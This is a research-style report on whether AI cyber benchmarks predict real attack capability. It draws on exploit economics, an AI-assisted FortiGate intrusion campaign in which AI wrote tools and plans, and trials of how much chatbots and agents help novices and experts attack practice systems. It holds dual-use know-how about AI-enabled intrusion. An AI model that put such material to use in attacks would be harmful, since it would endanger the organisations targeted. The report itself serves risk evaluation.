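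Organisations that hire Mandiant may have better defences than most, so its cases may include too few simple break-ins. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* shows that Mandiant's percentages also leave out investigations that never identified how the intruder got in. An intruder who logs in with a valid password probably leaves less evidence than one who exploits a flaw, so both studies may undercount stolen credentials. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) uses a broader measure and finds that weaknesses in logins and permissions played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations.

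Mandiant concludes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still stem from "fundamental human and systemic failures". This is a judgement about defenders, and it doesn't show how many of the attackers were unskilled, since experts can exploit an unpatched server as well as novices can.

### Why attackers reuse old exploits

Criminals who attack many computers at once ignore most of the flaws they could use. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites earlier research that found attacks on the web used only about 100 of 50,000 known flaws. The paper explains this with a model of an attacker who avoids unnecessary work.

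In the model, developing an exploit has a large fixed cost, while continuing to use it costs almost nothing. Owners gradually patch their machines, so the number still open to the exploit after time t is:

**N(t) = N × θ × e^(−λt)**

Here N is the total number of machines, θ is the share that had the flaw at the start, and λ is the speed of patching. The attacker develops another exploit only when the extra machines it would give access to are worth the cost.

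Suppose an exploit works on 100,000 machines and earns 10 cents a month from each, or $10,000 in total. Another exploit costs $30,000 to develop. If it attacks the same version of the same software, it reaches the same machines and adds nothing. If it reaches 10,000 different machines, it adds $1,000 a month at first. If patching halves that income every year, the new exploit will earn only about $17,000 over its lifetime, so the attacker is better off using only the old one.

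Allodi and colleagues checked the model against attacks that the security company Symantec had recorded on more than a million computers, each followed for up to three years. When attackers hit similar computers again, they usually used the same flaw. A later attack became more likely to use a different flaw only after about 800 days. Among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about a fifth still used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the research, estimated that attackers used an exploit for two years before replacing it.

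These findings suggest that an AI able to find hundreds of new flaws would help most criminals little, because they already ignore thousands. But this conclusion depends on exploits taking a lot of work to write. Allodi and colleagues found one clear case of attackers using two exploits for the same software version, Internet Explorer 7. The two had essentially the same code with different variable names, so the second took almost no extra work. If AI makes every exploit that easy to write, then under the model, attackers would adopt new ones much sooner.

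Allodi and colleagues also consider a different explanation: only a handful of people can write working exploits, and those people have limited time. They doubt this because many sellers compete in underground markets, but they had no data on exploit writers to rule it out. If this explanation is right, skill was scarce after all, and an AI that writes exploits would directly ease the shortage.

The attack records are also old, since the researchers collected them in 2013. The model excludes groups that pick a few valuable targets and tailor their attacks to them. It therefore describes past mass attacks much better than it predicts the behavior of states or of criminals who can get exploits cheaply.

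### The FortiGate campaign

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a mass attack on FortiGates, which are firewalls made by Fortinet. They control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and staff can also use them to connect to the network from outside. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group seeking money, broke into more than 600 of these devices in over 55 countries.

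The attacker used software to scan the internet for FortiGates whose management page was open to anyone, then try commonly reused passwords. The affected devices required only a password, and the attacker didn't exploit any flaw in them. The attacker then copied each device's configuration file, which held recoverable passwords for remote access and a map of the internal network. Scripts written with AI decrypted and sorted these files.

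With the stolen passwords, the attacker logged in to the victims' networks as an employee would. Another AI-written tool sorted the networks by size, ran free scanning programs and listed promising targets. At several organisations the attacker took over Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages a network's accounts, and copied the entire credential database. The attacker used a standard method and free hacking software. In at least one case, the main administrator's password was either weak or the same as one stored in the firewall.

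The attacker then targeted backup servers. Ransomware groups often do this so that victims can't restore their files, but Amazon doesn't report any ransomware or ransom demands in this campaign.

Amazon knows these details because the attacker left plans, victims' data and source code unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. The files show that the attacker used at least two commercial AI services extensively. The attacker used one to write tools and to plan attacks, with step-by-step instructions and estimated chances of success. The attacker used a second for help inside particular networks, and once gave it a victim's full network layout and working passwords and asked how to reach more machines.

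The attacker's notes also record repeated failures because services had been patched, ports were closed, or a flaw didn't apply to the victim's version of the software. One victim's main systems were "well-protected", according to the notes. Amazon found that the attacker couldn't compile custom exploits, fix failed ones or improvise when a plan didn't work. When defences were sound, the attacker moved on to an easier victim.

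### What a better model would have changed

Amazon says an operation of this scale would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. If so, AI gave a weak attacker large operational uplift, as people who worry about modest skills would expect. But Amazon had no similar attacker without AI for comparison, and it doesn't say how many of the 600 break-ins led to any loss.

The methods that worked were easier than most CTF puzzles. In the Harbour Parcels puzzle, the player has to notice a flaw in the website's code, whereas this attacker tried common passwords. The AI mainly contributed ordinary programming and instructions for well-known tools. Splunk had already found that 2024 models were highly accurate on many common attack procedures. The successful break-ins therefore did not depend on a high Cybench score, and a model with a poor score might have been good enough.

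A model with a higher score could have made more difference in the attempts that failed. Hacking tests measure the ability to compile an exploit and work out why it failed, and an agent that did both reliably might have got into some of the networks the attacker abandoned. But known exploits don't work on properly patched services, so a better model would have had to find a new flaw or another route into those.

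Amazon doesn't name the attacker's models, so it's unclear from this case how much they limited the results. By then, leading models could solve most of the CTF puzzles their developers tested them on. The attacker may have had weaker models, met refusals or lacked the knowledge to use the answers. If the models were named, the notes could be used to compare their test scores with a real operation, which is rarely possible.

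Other criminals do depend on exploits. AWS also reported that the Interlock ransomware group attacked organisations through a critical flaw in Cisco's firewall-management software. The flaw could let an outsider take full control without logging in. For such a group, a model's score on finding and exploiting flaws is more relevant than for the FortiGate attacker.

### Skill or labour

Sceptics can reply that the FortiGate attack was easy before AI. On this view the attacker was short of time, and AI adds attacks only where a lack of labour was holding criminals back.

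Skill and labour are hard to separate, because someone who lacks the skill to automate a task needs more labour to do it. Suppose it takes half an hour to read a FortiGate configuration file by hand and pick out the useful passwords. Doing this for 600 devices would take 300 hours, or seven and a half 40-hour weeks, which is longer than the campaign lasted. A competent programmer might write a script for the job in a day. AI would save that programmer a day, but would save more than seven weeks for somebody who couldn't write the script.

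Amazon rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium. The attacker could run standard tools but struggled to develop new ones, so AI probably supplied some skill as well as labour. That skill was modest, though, and models had it well before they could solve the hardest puzzles.

Anthropic's misuse records also suggest that attackers mostly use AI for familiar work. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malicious software, but only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a network. Verizon, which worked with Anthropic on its report, adds that most AI-assisted malware used well-known techniques, and that in the median case 55 existing malicious programs already did the same thing.

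Guru and colleagues found that attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score they gave each account. They also saw more low- and mid-skilled attackers using AI in live operations during the second half of the year. But the score measures how concerning a case looks to Anthropic and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The sample also included only accounts that Anthropic had caught and could describe in detail, so they may not be typical.

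Even if AI supplied only labour, the harm could be large, since more attempts raise the expected loss in Murray and colleagues' formula. But losses may grow more slowly than attempts, because the number of easy victims is limited. A firewall with an exposed management page and a common password is open to every attacker who scans for it. If AI brings in more attackers who target the same firewalls, some will break into organisations that another criminal would have robbed anyway.

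## Whether contest results predict professional skill in people

Hackers competed in CTFs long before AI developers used them as tests, and employers treat the results as a sign of talent. The NSA, Google and Facebook organise contests to find recruits, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022). Some employers also screen applicants with CTF puzzles. If the scores predict professional skill in people, that is some reason to take a model's score seriously, and if they don't, the sceptics' case is stronger.

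### Evidence from contestants

There is very little direct evidence on whether contest scores predict performance at work. No published study seems to have correlated CTF scores with job ratings or with earnings from bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. A convincing study would follow contestants into work and compare their scores with their managers' ratings, the results of their penetration tests or their bounty earnings.

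Zhang and colleagues, who built Cybench, call CTFs "well-established tools to teach and measure cybersecurity skills". They cite *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges* (Švábenský and colleagues, 2021), which compares the topics of CTF puzzles with a curriculum. That study shows what contestants practise, but not whether high scorers do better at work.

The closest evidence is Wee, Bashir and Memon's *Self-efficacy in Cybersecurity Tasks and its Relationship with Cybersecurity Competition*, which surveyed former contestants in a New York University competition. The 89 security workers in the sample reported that competitions had taught them skills they used in their jobs, especially reverse engineering and analysis. These are the workers' own impressions, and the group excludes people who learned little and chose another career. Even if the contests taught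 useful skills, the best scorers didn't necessarily become the best employees.

Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, surveyed 29 people who had tried puzzles from an Austrian national contest. Two of the four self-described beginners solved a beginner-level puzzle about exploiting a faulty program, as did all 14 people who rated themselves higher. The beginners took three hours on average and the experts about 37 minutes. This suggests the puzzle measured some kind of skill, but the groups are tiny, and contestants may judge their own skill partly by how they do in contests.

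Some education researchers make stronger claims. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a review of CTFs in schools, concludes that the skills are "transferable to professional settings". Students in the programme it cites for this averaged a success rate above 70% on CTF tasks, which shows mainly that they had learned to solve CTF tasks. *CTF for education* (2026) leaves it to future researchers to measure how well different kinds of contest teach security skills.

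Newer contest scores are weaker evidence of a person's own ability, because some contests allow AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that in one such contest, 64% of participants who knew little about capture-the-flag contests but a lot about AI had intermediate to high scores.

### Which skills the puzzles cover

Švábenský and colleagues searched 15,963 written contest solutions for keywords that matched topics in a standard security curriculum. Cryptography and network security came up most often, while the human side of security, such as deceiving employees, got little coverage. Keywords are a rough measure because they show what solvers wrote about but not how much skill each topic required.

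*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) claims that well-designed CTFs "cover most real-world cybersecurity scenarios". Its examples are technical categories, such as faulty programs and encryption. Breaking a cipher with number theory shows real ability, but a criminal who logs in with a stolen password doesn't need that ability. In Verizon's breach data, attackers got in through deception and stolen credentials more often than through software flaws.

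Švábenský's results therefore suggest that a CTF score is probably best at predicting how well someone will find software flaws, and worst at predicting how well they will pose as an employee on a call to a help desk.

### Aptitude tests with measured validity

Armed forces have better data than contest organisers because they test many recruits and record how those recruits do in training. Their published tests are written exams on computing and reasoning, so the results are only indirect evidence about CTFs, but they show how well a short test can predict performance in this field.

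Researchers usually report a test's validity as a correlation, r. A value of 0 means the test and the outcome have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means one predicts the other perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in the outcome that the test accounts for.

In the largest study, Trippe and colleagues gave the US military's Cyber Test to trainees at the start of eight technical courses (*Development of a Cyber/Information Technology Knowledge Test for Military Enlisted Technical Training*, 2014). *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022) describes a similar test for Swedish conscripts.

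| Test | People | Correlation with course results |
|---|---|---|
| US Cyber Test | 1,127 trainees | .37 |
| US general test of verbal and mathematical ability | The same trainees | .41 |
| Swedish cyber test | 27 conscripts who finished training | .52 |
| Reasoning part of the Swedish cyber test | The same conscripts | .61 |
| Computer-knowledge part of the Swedish cyber test | The same conscripts | .12 |
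| Swedish general ability test | The same conscripts | .22 |

The US Cyber Test accounted for about 14% of the variation in grades, slightly less than the general test. Using both tests raised the correlation by only .05. These figures are low partly because the military had already rejected weaker applicants, which left less variation for a test to predict. Trippe and colleagues estimated that the correlations for all applicants would be .64 for the Cyber Test and .73 for the general test.

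The Swedish cyber test did better than the country's general test, but with only 27 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .17 to .75. The Swedish forces also gave candidates a practical cyber test, which might have been closer to a CTF, but the paper doesn't cover its results.

Course results are also an imperfect substitute for performance at work. *From C++ to Conscientiousness* (Dreibelbis, 2019) measured job performance directly, using supervisors' ratings of 139 security employees. Employees who were more conscientious, keener to learn or better at solving problems tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of about .3 for each trait. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* notes that technical knowledge had no statistically significant relationship with the ratings. Professional certificates didn't predict them either.

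In a study of military cyber operations, *Predictors of Cyber Performance*, Uhl, Burbelo and colleagues (2020) found instead that knowledge of the field was one of the two strongest predictors of supervisors' ratings. The other was an interest in physical activities, which may reflect military supervisors' values more than the demands of hacking. It is hard to choose between the two studies because the jobs and the supervisors differed. Dawson and Thomson (2018), in *The Future Cybersecurity Workforce*, had already complained of a "paucity of quantitative assessment" of the aptitudes that security professionals need.

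Research on other occupations gives more reason to trust contests. The Swedish paper cites a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter, which found that the best single predictor of job ratings was a work sample, a test where applicants do part of the job. Its correlation with ratings was .54, compared with .51 for tests of cognitive ability. A realistic puzzle about a flawed website is close to a work sample for a penetration tester, but much further from the work of a ransomware group's manager.

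### Traits that a score only signals

Even if a study found that good CTF players make good security workers, the puzzles might not test the skills that make them good at their jobs. Most people who spend a weekend taking a program apart for fun are curious, persistent and already comfortable with computers. These traits are useful in most security jobs, so contest scores could predict performance even in a job that never involves taking a program apart.

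In *Profiling cybersecurity competition participants*, Bashir, Wee and colleagues (2017) surveyed 588 contestants and found that the contestants' interests, approach to decisions and confidence in their own ability predicted how well the competition worked as a recruitment tool.

Military psychologists use this kind of signal deliberately. Trippe and colleagues describe knowledge tests as indirect measures of interest and motivation as well as skill. A recruit who can explain how networks work has probably chosen to learn about them. In the trial of the Cyber Test, recruits who said they had built or repaired computers tended to know more about cyber topics.

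Contest scores and job performance can have a sizeable correlation just because both are related to general ability. Suppose general ability correlates at .6 with contest scores and at .5 with job performance, and scores and performance have nothing else in common. They will then correlate with each other at .6 × .5 = .30, even though the skills specific to contests don't help on the job.

In the American results, general ability could account for most of the correlation between the Cyber Test and grades. In the trial, the general test correlated with different versions of the Cyber Test at between .53 and .81, after correction for the selection of recruits. It correlated with grades at .73. If general ability were the only link, the Cyber Test should have correlated with grades at between about .39 and .59. The actual correlation was .64, so knowledge of computers, or interest in them, probably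 contributed too. This calculation is approximate because the figures come from different groups of recruits.

If persistent people do well both in contests and at work, hiring high scorers is sensible, and an employer may not care why scores predict job performance. The reason matters when someone scores high without being persistent, for example by copying the answers.

### Why the inference may fail for a model

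Published solutions can inflate a model's score much more than a person's. Švábenský and colleagues collected nearly 16,000 solutions. A contestant might read a few hundred of them, and remembering those would take some dedication. A model can learn from far more if its developer includes them in the training data, so its high score on old puzzles may show neither dedication nor an ability to solve new ones.

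An exploit that a model has memorized can still be useful in a real attack if it targets an old flaw in widely used software, because it may work on any machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix. But a memorized method for finding the flag on a fictional courier's website is useless anywhere else.

A model's skills can also be much more uneven than a person's. An employer can reasonably assume that someone who writes browser exploits can also search a website for a forgotten login page, but the same assumption about a model could be wrong. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better at exploitation than at evasion, and the agent that Wiz Research and Irregular tried on a real incident missed an exposed management page. An analyst therefore has to test a model on each skill separately, including skills too basic to test in a professional.

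A score can be evidence of some traits, such as persistence, in people but not necessarily in models. Dreibelbis concludes that persistent problem solving is a key factor in security work, and a person who finishes a puzzle after 20 hours has shown it. An agent may work for 20 hours because its operator set a high limit on how much text it could process. Its attempt shows persistence only if it kept trying useful ideas instead of repeating the same mistakes.

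Attention may also matter to professional performance. In *Investigating Cyber Performance*, two measures of attention accounted for 53% to 60% of the variation in the performance of incident responders, who deal with attacks on their organisations. That is a very high share for two measures, and it may be an overestimate if they were chosen and tested on the same data. Even if the result holds for people, it gives no reason to expect that a model that solves puzzles will notice an unusual event on a busy network.

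### Why it may hold better than sceptics say

In some ways a test of a model is more direct than a test of a person, because people change between a contest and a job. When the 27 Swedish conscripts retook their cyber test about 15 months later, their two sets of scores correlated at only .60. The researchers suspect that guessing and lack of sleep affected the scores. An open-weight model that an attacker downloads is identical to the one a laboratory tested, although its results still vary from run to run and depend on the agent framework.

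A model can also be copied, so it could be dangerous even with a success rate too low to be useful in an employee. An employer who hires a contest winner gets one person's working hours, but an attacker can run as many copies of a model as they can afford. Suppose a person and a model each have a 2% chance of breaking into a randomly chosen company, and each attempt takes a day. The person would average five break-ins in a year of 250 working days, while 1,000 copies of the model would average 20 on the first day.

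But 1,000 copies of a model would have less varied skills than 1,000 different hackers. If the model can't get past a particular security product, every copy is likely to fail at every company that uses it, while someone in a large group of people might know a way around it. The copies' 20 victims would probably have similar weaknesses, so a single software update might have protected many of them. Sending more copies against a company that has already resisted the model may also add little, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

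An attacker can partly make up for a model's uneven skills by using it only for the work it does well. A company hiring a penetration tester needs someone who can agree the limits of the test, avoid damaging the client's systems and explain the findings. A ransomware group that already has people to choose victims and negotiate could use a model only to write exploits. The model's score on exploitation might be more informative to that group than a job candidate's score would be to an employer, who needs the candidate's other skills too.

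## What AI agents score alone and what people gain from AI

A ransomware group that uses AI to write exploits still needs someone to instruct the model and check its work. If that person does either badly, the group gains less than the model's score alone suggests. Researchers can measure human uplift by comparing how well people do hacking tasks with and without AI. In a trial that began in 2025, people gained little from chatbots. Within months, AI agents solved all the trial's challenges almost unaided.

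### Meta's trial in 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of whether Meta's Llama 3 405B helped 62 of the company's employees attack practice machines. Half were specialists in offensive security, and the others had technical jobs but no such expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour attacking one machine with only internet search for help, then an hour attacking a different machine of similar difficulty with Llama available as a chatbot. Each attack had four phases: mapping the network, identifying a flaw, exploiting it and gaining higher privileges.

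The 31 novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it. None completed all four phases in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. A test of how quickly the novices completed phases gave a p-value of 0.34, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time. The p-value for the experts was 0.75.

Every volunteer worked without the model first, so practice may have improved their results with it. But those results could have suffered because some sessions ran late and one volunteer didn't like to interrupt the model's long answers in front of observers. Wan and colleagues concede that the trial could detect only large effects.

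Of the 31 novice volunteers, 22 thought they had learned faster with the model, but feeling helped had almost no correlation with time saved.

Llama 3 405B also did badly alone in simulated ransomware attacks on a Windows machine. It found open ports and services, but all its attempts to exploit them failed. The autonomous results and the human trial therefore agreed in 2024. *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (2024) found that human feedback significantly reduced models' failures on CTF puzzles, and concluded that models were not ready to replace human expertise.

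### RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on challenges in network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND gave AI to about half of them, chosen at random, so this trial avoided Meta's problem with practice.

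The participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds, some of whom had cybersecurity knowledge. They had eight hours. Those with AI used leading chatbots of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. RAND measured how many people completed each of three attack chains.

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
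|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points more with AI | 5 percentage points more with AI |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster with AI | 1.4 times faster with AI |

The gains in completion were generally not statistically significant, and neither was the novices' gain in speed. The speed figures include only people who finished. If AI enabled weaker people to finish, but slowly, their times would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the figures would understate how much AI speeds up any one person.

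AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people the basic skills or the motivation to carry on. They advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. A would-be criminal who used to give up after an hour might now keep going. Based on this evidence, though, most would still fail at a difficult attack.

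Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people gained from models with safeguards, and an attacker using an unrestricted model might have gained more.

### Why an 18-point gain can be insignificant

Suppose half of RAND's participants were novices, about 40 with AI and 40 without. If 16 of the 40 with AI and nine of the 40 without it completed the easiest chain, the completion rates would be 40% and 22.5%, a gain of 17.5 percentage points.

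The standard error measures how much that gain would typically vary if RAND repeated the trial with different people:

**Standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. The standard error in this example is about 10 points, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 20 points. The true gain could plausibly be from −2 to 37 points. The result is not significant because that range includes zero, but the range also includes gains large enough to more than double the novices' completion rate.

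A trial of this size would miss a true gain of 18 points more than half the time. Researchers would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, and about 1,300 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a gain of 5 points.

The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain. RAND found a 13-point gap between their gains, but with 40 people in each of four groups, the margin of error on that gap would be about 28 points. So it is too early to conclude that AI helps novices more, and Aguirre and colleagues themselves call the evidence limited.

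The harder chains give almost no information about small gains. If AI tripled a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%, a trial with 40 people per group would average 0.4 successes without AI and 1.2 with it, a difference too small to notice. Among 10,000 novice attackers, the same improvement would mean 200 more successes.

Researchers who study whether AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons have the same difficulty. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several such trials. Neither a trial with 30 experts nor one with eight participants found that AI helped significantly. A laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant gain on its main measure and only a modest benefit on intermediate steps. Yet 57 novices who worked on biology tasks on a computer were about four times as accurate with AI. Small samples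 can't explain all of these differences, since the largest trial also found no significant gain on its main measure. The kind of task probably mattered too.

Developers should therefore be careful about treating a statistically insignificant result as reassuring. To show that a model adds little, they would have to choose the largest gain they could accept and run a trial big enough to rule out anything larger. If they chose 10 points and the model made no difference, they would need about 330 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger gain.

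### The same challenges without novices

RAND then gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands on a user's computer. It used two publicly available models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and that model fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20.

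The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people stepped in only when a process got stuck. In one run, an agent used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so the reported time and cost may be slightly too low. The run also suggests that an agent might reuse access left by an earlier intruder.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. The inference is reasonable, but no novices took part in the retest. A novice might struggle to install the agent, fail to notice that it was stuck, or give up when it refused a request. The targets also had no defenders, so the retest doesn't show that a novice could break into a company that watches its network.

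The two studies still show that how much one generation of AI helps people can be a poor guide to what the next generation will do. Anyone relying on the trial alone would have wrongly expected the harder chains to remain out of reach. Autonomous scores gave a better indication, because models' results on CTF puzzles rose steeply during 2025. This supports treating scores as an early warning, at least for attacks on passive test systems.

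A small improvement in a model can produce a large gain for a novice. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a chatbot can always do four of them but never the fifth, which a novice has a 10% chance of completing. The chatbot scores 80% on the separate steps, but a novice using it completes 10% of attacks. If the next model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, its score rises by 15 points, while the novice's completion rate rises from 10% to 77% (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

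### When the person is the bottleneck

RAND's second study used newer models that could run commands themselves and didn't need a person to ask them the right questions. Because RAND made these changes together, the results can't show how much each one contributed.

A university contest gives better evidence of what people contribute, because people and agents had the same models. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* describes a 24-hour event with 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points. The 41 participants in the study could use a chat assistant with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. The researchers also ran these models in four agent frameworks on the same challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It took about four hours and used about $95 in model fees.

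Before the contest, most participants said they liked to understand commands before running them. But in the chat logs, they rejected fewer than 1% of the assistant's suggestions and usually came back with the output within half a minute. Their most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask the assistant to solve it. They were often only copying text between the model and the computer, which an agent framework does faster.

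People with little experience of AI also got worse answers. They succeeded in 27% of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 62% for more experienced users. Inexperienced users also received nearly all the refusals, sometimes because of how they phrased a question. One person asked for a target's social security number. Some of the refusals in RAND's trial may have had a similar cause, in which case they would have stopped novices more than skilled attackers.

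Skilled players gave the model guidance it lacked, such as which approach looked promising, and pointed out details such as a deliberate delay in a server's replies. Some beginners also did well. One had no experience in any contest subject but asked the model to explain unfamiliar ideas, used the answers in later requests and solved several challenges.

The contest doesn't measure uplift, because there was no comparison group without AI. It also favours the agents somewhat, because the second-place result was the best of 12 combinations of model and framework, and each agent had up to three attempts per challenge. Agents that could use only a fixed set of tools did much worse with the same models. With the weaker Haiku 3.5, the best framework's score fell from 4,900 points to 1,100. Human teams solved a larger share of the reverse-engineering challenges than the agents.

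Newer models may have closed that gap on small programs. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two reverse-engineering challenges from an earlier study of 48 people. They ran every model five times on each challenge and scored each written answer on seven points of understanding. On both challenges, the scores of GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K3 were high enough to rule out an average more than one point below that of the best human analysts.

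The agents gathered code from all over the program and seldom went back to it, whereas people returned to the same functions repeatedly. The agents' method uses a lot of memory. Doria and colleagues found that between 1.9% and 39.1% of 4,000 real programs, depending on the type, wouldn't fit into a model's working memory of a million tokens. The agents' results on two small programs may therefore overstate how well they would do on large commercial software.

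### Gains for novices

Once an agent can complete a whole attack, its autonomous score is a much better guide to what a novice could gain. Anyone who can start the agent and let it run should succeed about as often as it does by itself, so their gain is roughly the agent's success rate minus their own. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, a novice who would succeed 2% of the time without it gains 88 percentage points, and an expert who would succeed 70% of the time gains 20.

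This calculation fails if the person hinders the agent, as many contest players hindered their assistant. It also depends on the novice being able to choose a suitable target and recognise a false report of success. RAND's researchers had a fixed set of targets, so they didn't have to choose their own.

Some direct evidence comes from Schachner and Wachter, who gave a novice an agent framework and five puzzles from the Austrian contest. She solved four. The novice was one of the two authors, had about six years of experience running computer systems, and had first practised on puzzles from another competition. Her result suggests that an agent can help a technical person enter a new field, but it is little evidence of how an agent would help someone who has never used a command line.

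### Gains for experts

Experts have less room to improve on easy tasks because they can already do most of them. For experts, speed and the number of targets may be more useful measures than completion.

The contest company Hack The Box has published the most data on skilled teams. Its three-day NeuroGrid contest had 36 challenges. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Hack The Box says in *Stop hiring like it's 2025* that the teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was only 1.7, but the best teams with AI worked three to four times as fast per challenge. Lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than those without it.

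Hack The Box concludes that AI gave elite teams more speed rather than more skill. But teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have been better or more motivated to begin with. The contest was also designed for AI agents, so some teams may have left nearly all the work to them. In that case, the figures mix what experts gain from AI with what AI can do in their place. Hack The Box also sells training, and its article urges companies to train staff in AI.

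Similarly, the number of teams that solved every challenge in a yearly Hack The Box contest rose from three in 2025 to 15 in 2026, according to Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team*. This is weak evidence about AI because the number and mix of challenges also changed.

The best controlled evidence on skilled hackers is still Meta's study, in which 31 experts gained nothing measurable from a 2024 chatbot. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned experts to work with or without a 2026 agent. Such a trial would be especially useful because capable attackers can choose valuable targets and correct an agent's mistakes. An agent that saves them a month of work could do more harm than one that helps a thousand beginners break into unimportant machines.

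### Gains from replacing the operator

An agent can also increase the number of attacks without making anyone more skilled. If an hour-long attack needs only three minutes of a person's attention, one operator could supervise 20 at once.

These gains enter the formula that Murray and colleagues use for expected yearly loss at different points.

| Who or what changes | Part of the formula that would rise | Best evidence so far |
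|---|---|---|
| Novices complete attacks that were beyond them | Number of attackers | Small, mostly insignificant gains from 2025 chatbots; RAND's agents did much better, but without novices |
| Experts work faster or succeed more often | Attempts per attacker, and chance of success | No measurable gain in Meta's 2024 trial; large gains in speed in NeuroGrid, without random assignment |
| Agents do the operator's work | Attempts per attacker | RAND's agents solved every challenge for under $20 in total, on undefended systems |

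Tests of an agent alone are most directly relevant to replacing the human operator, because in both cases the agent works without a person. Agents are also becoming cheap enough to replace operators. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), some versions of an agent that outperformed nine of ten professionals cost $18 an hour, while a professional cost $60.

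Criminals may save less than that comparison suggests. Conti paid an average of about $1,800 a month, or roughly $11 an hour for a 160-hour month, so an agent at $18 an hour would have cost more. But the affiliates who broke into networks for Conti usually took about 80% of the ransom. A group that could replace its affiliates with agents would keep far more of its income, though it would still need someone to negotiate.

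### A trial that would separate these gains

Researchers could measure what the person contributes by giving the same tasks to more groups. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and AI models alone. Suppose that in a hacking trial with this design, novices succeed 10% of the time without AI, the agent alone 80%, and novices with the agent 60%. The agent's uplift to novices is 50 points, but the novices' mistakes lower the success rate by 20 points compared with leaving the agent alone. If novices with the agent succeeded 90% of the time, their involvement would add 10 points.

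The trial would also need a group of experts using the agent, which the biology study's four groups don't include. Comparing this group with experts working alone and the agent working alone would show whether AI helps skilled attackers achieve more or only reduces their work.

Trials with people take so long that the AI may be out of date before the results appear. RAND published its results on 28 May 2026, more than eight months after the trial began. AISI estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it would have more than tripled in that time. Rerunning the agents costs a few dollars, and researchers can do it for every new model. They could therefore test agents often and run human trials occasionally, to check how much of the agents' measured ability people can use.

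## Whether results from test systems carry over to live, defended networks

RAND's agents solved their challenges on machines that nobody was monitoring. A company's network has no planted weaknesses, so an attacker has to find the ones that exist, and it may have staff and software that detect intruders and respond. Researchers have now tested agents on several networks without planted weaknesses, but seldom against defenders who respond.

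### The first two government ranges

AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to take it over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in three, one more than Axios had reported.

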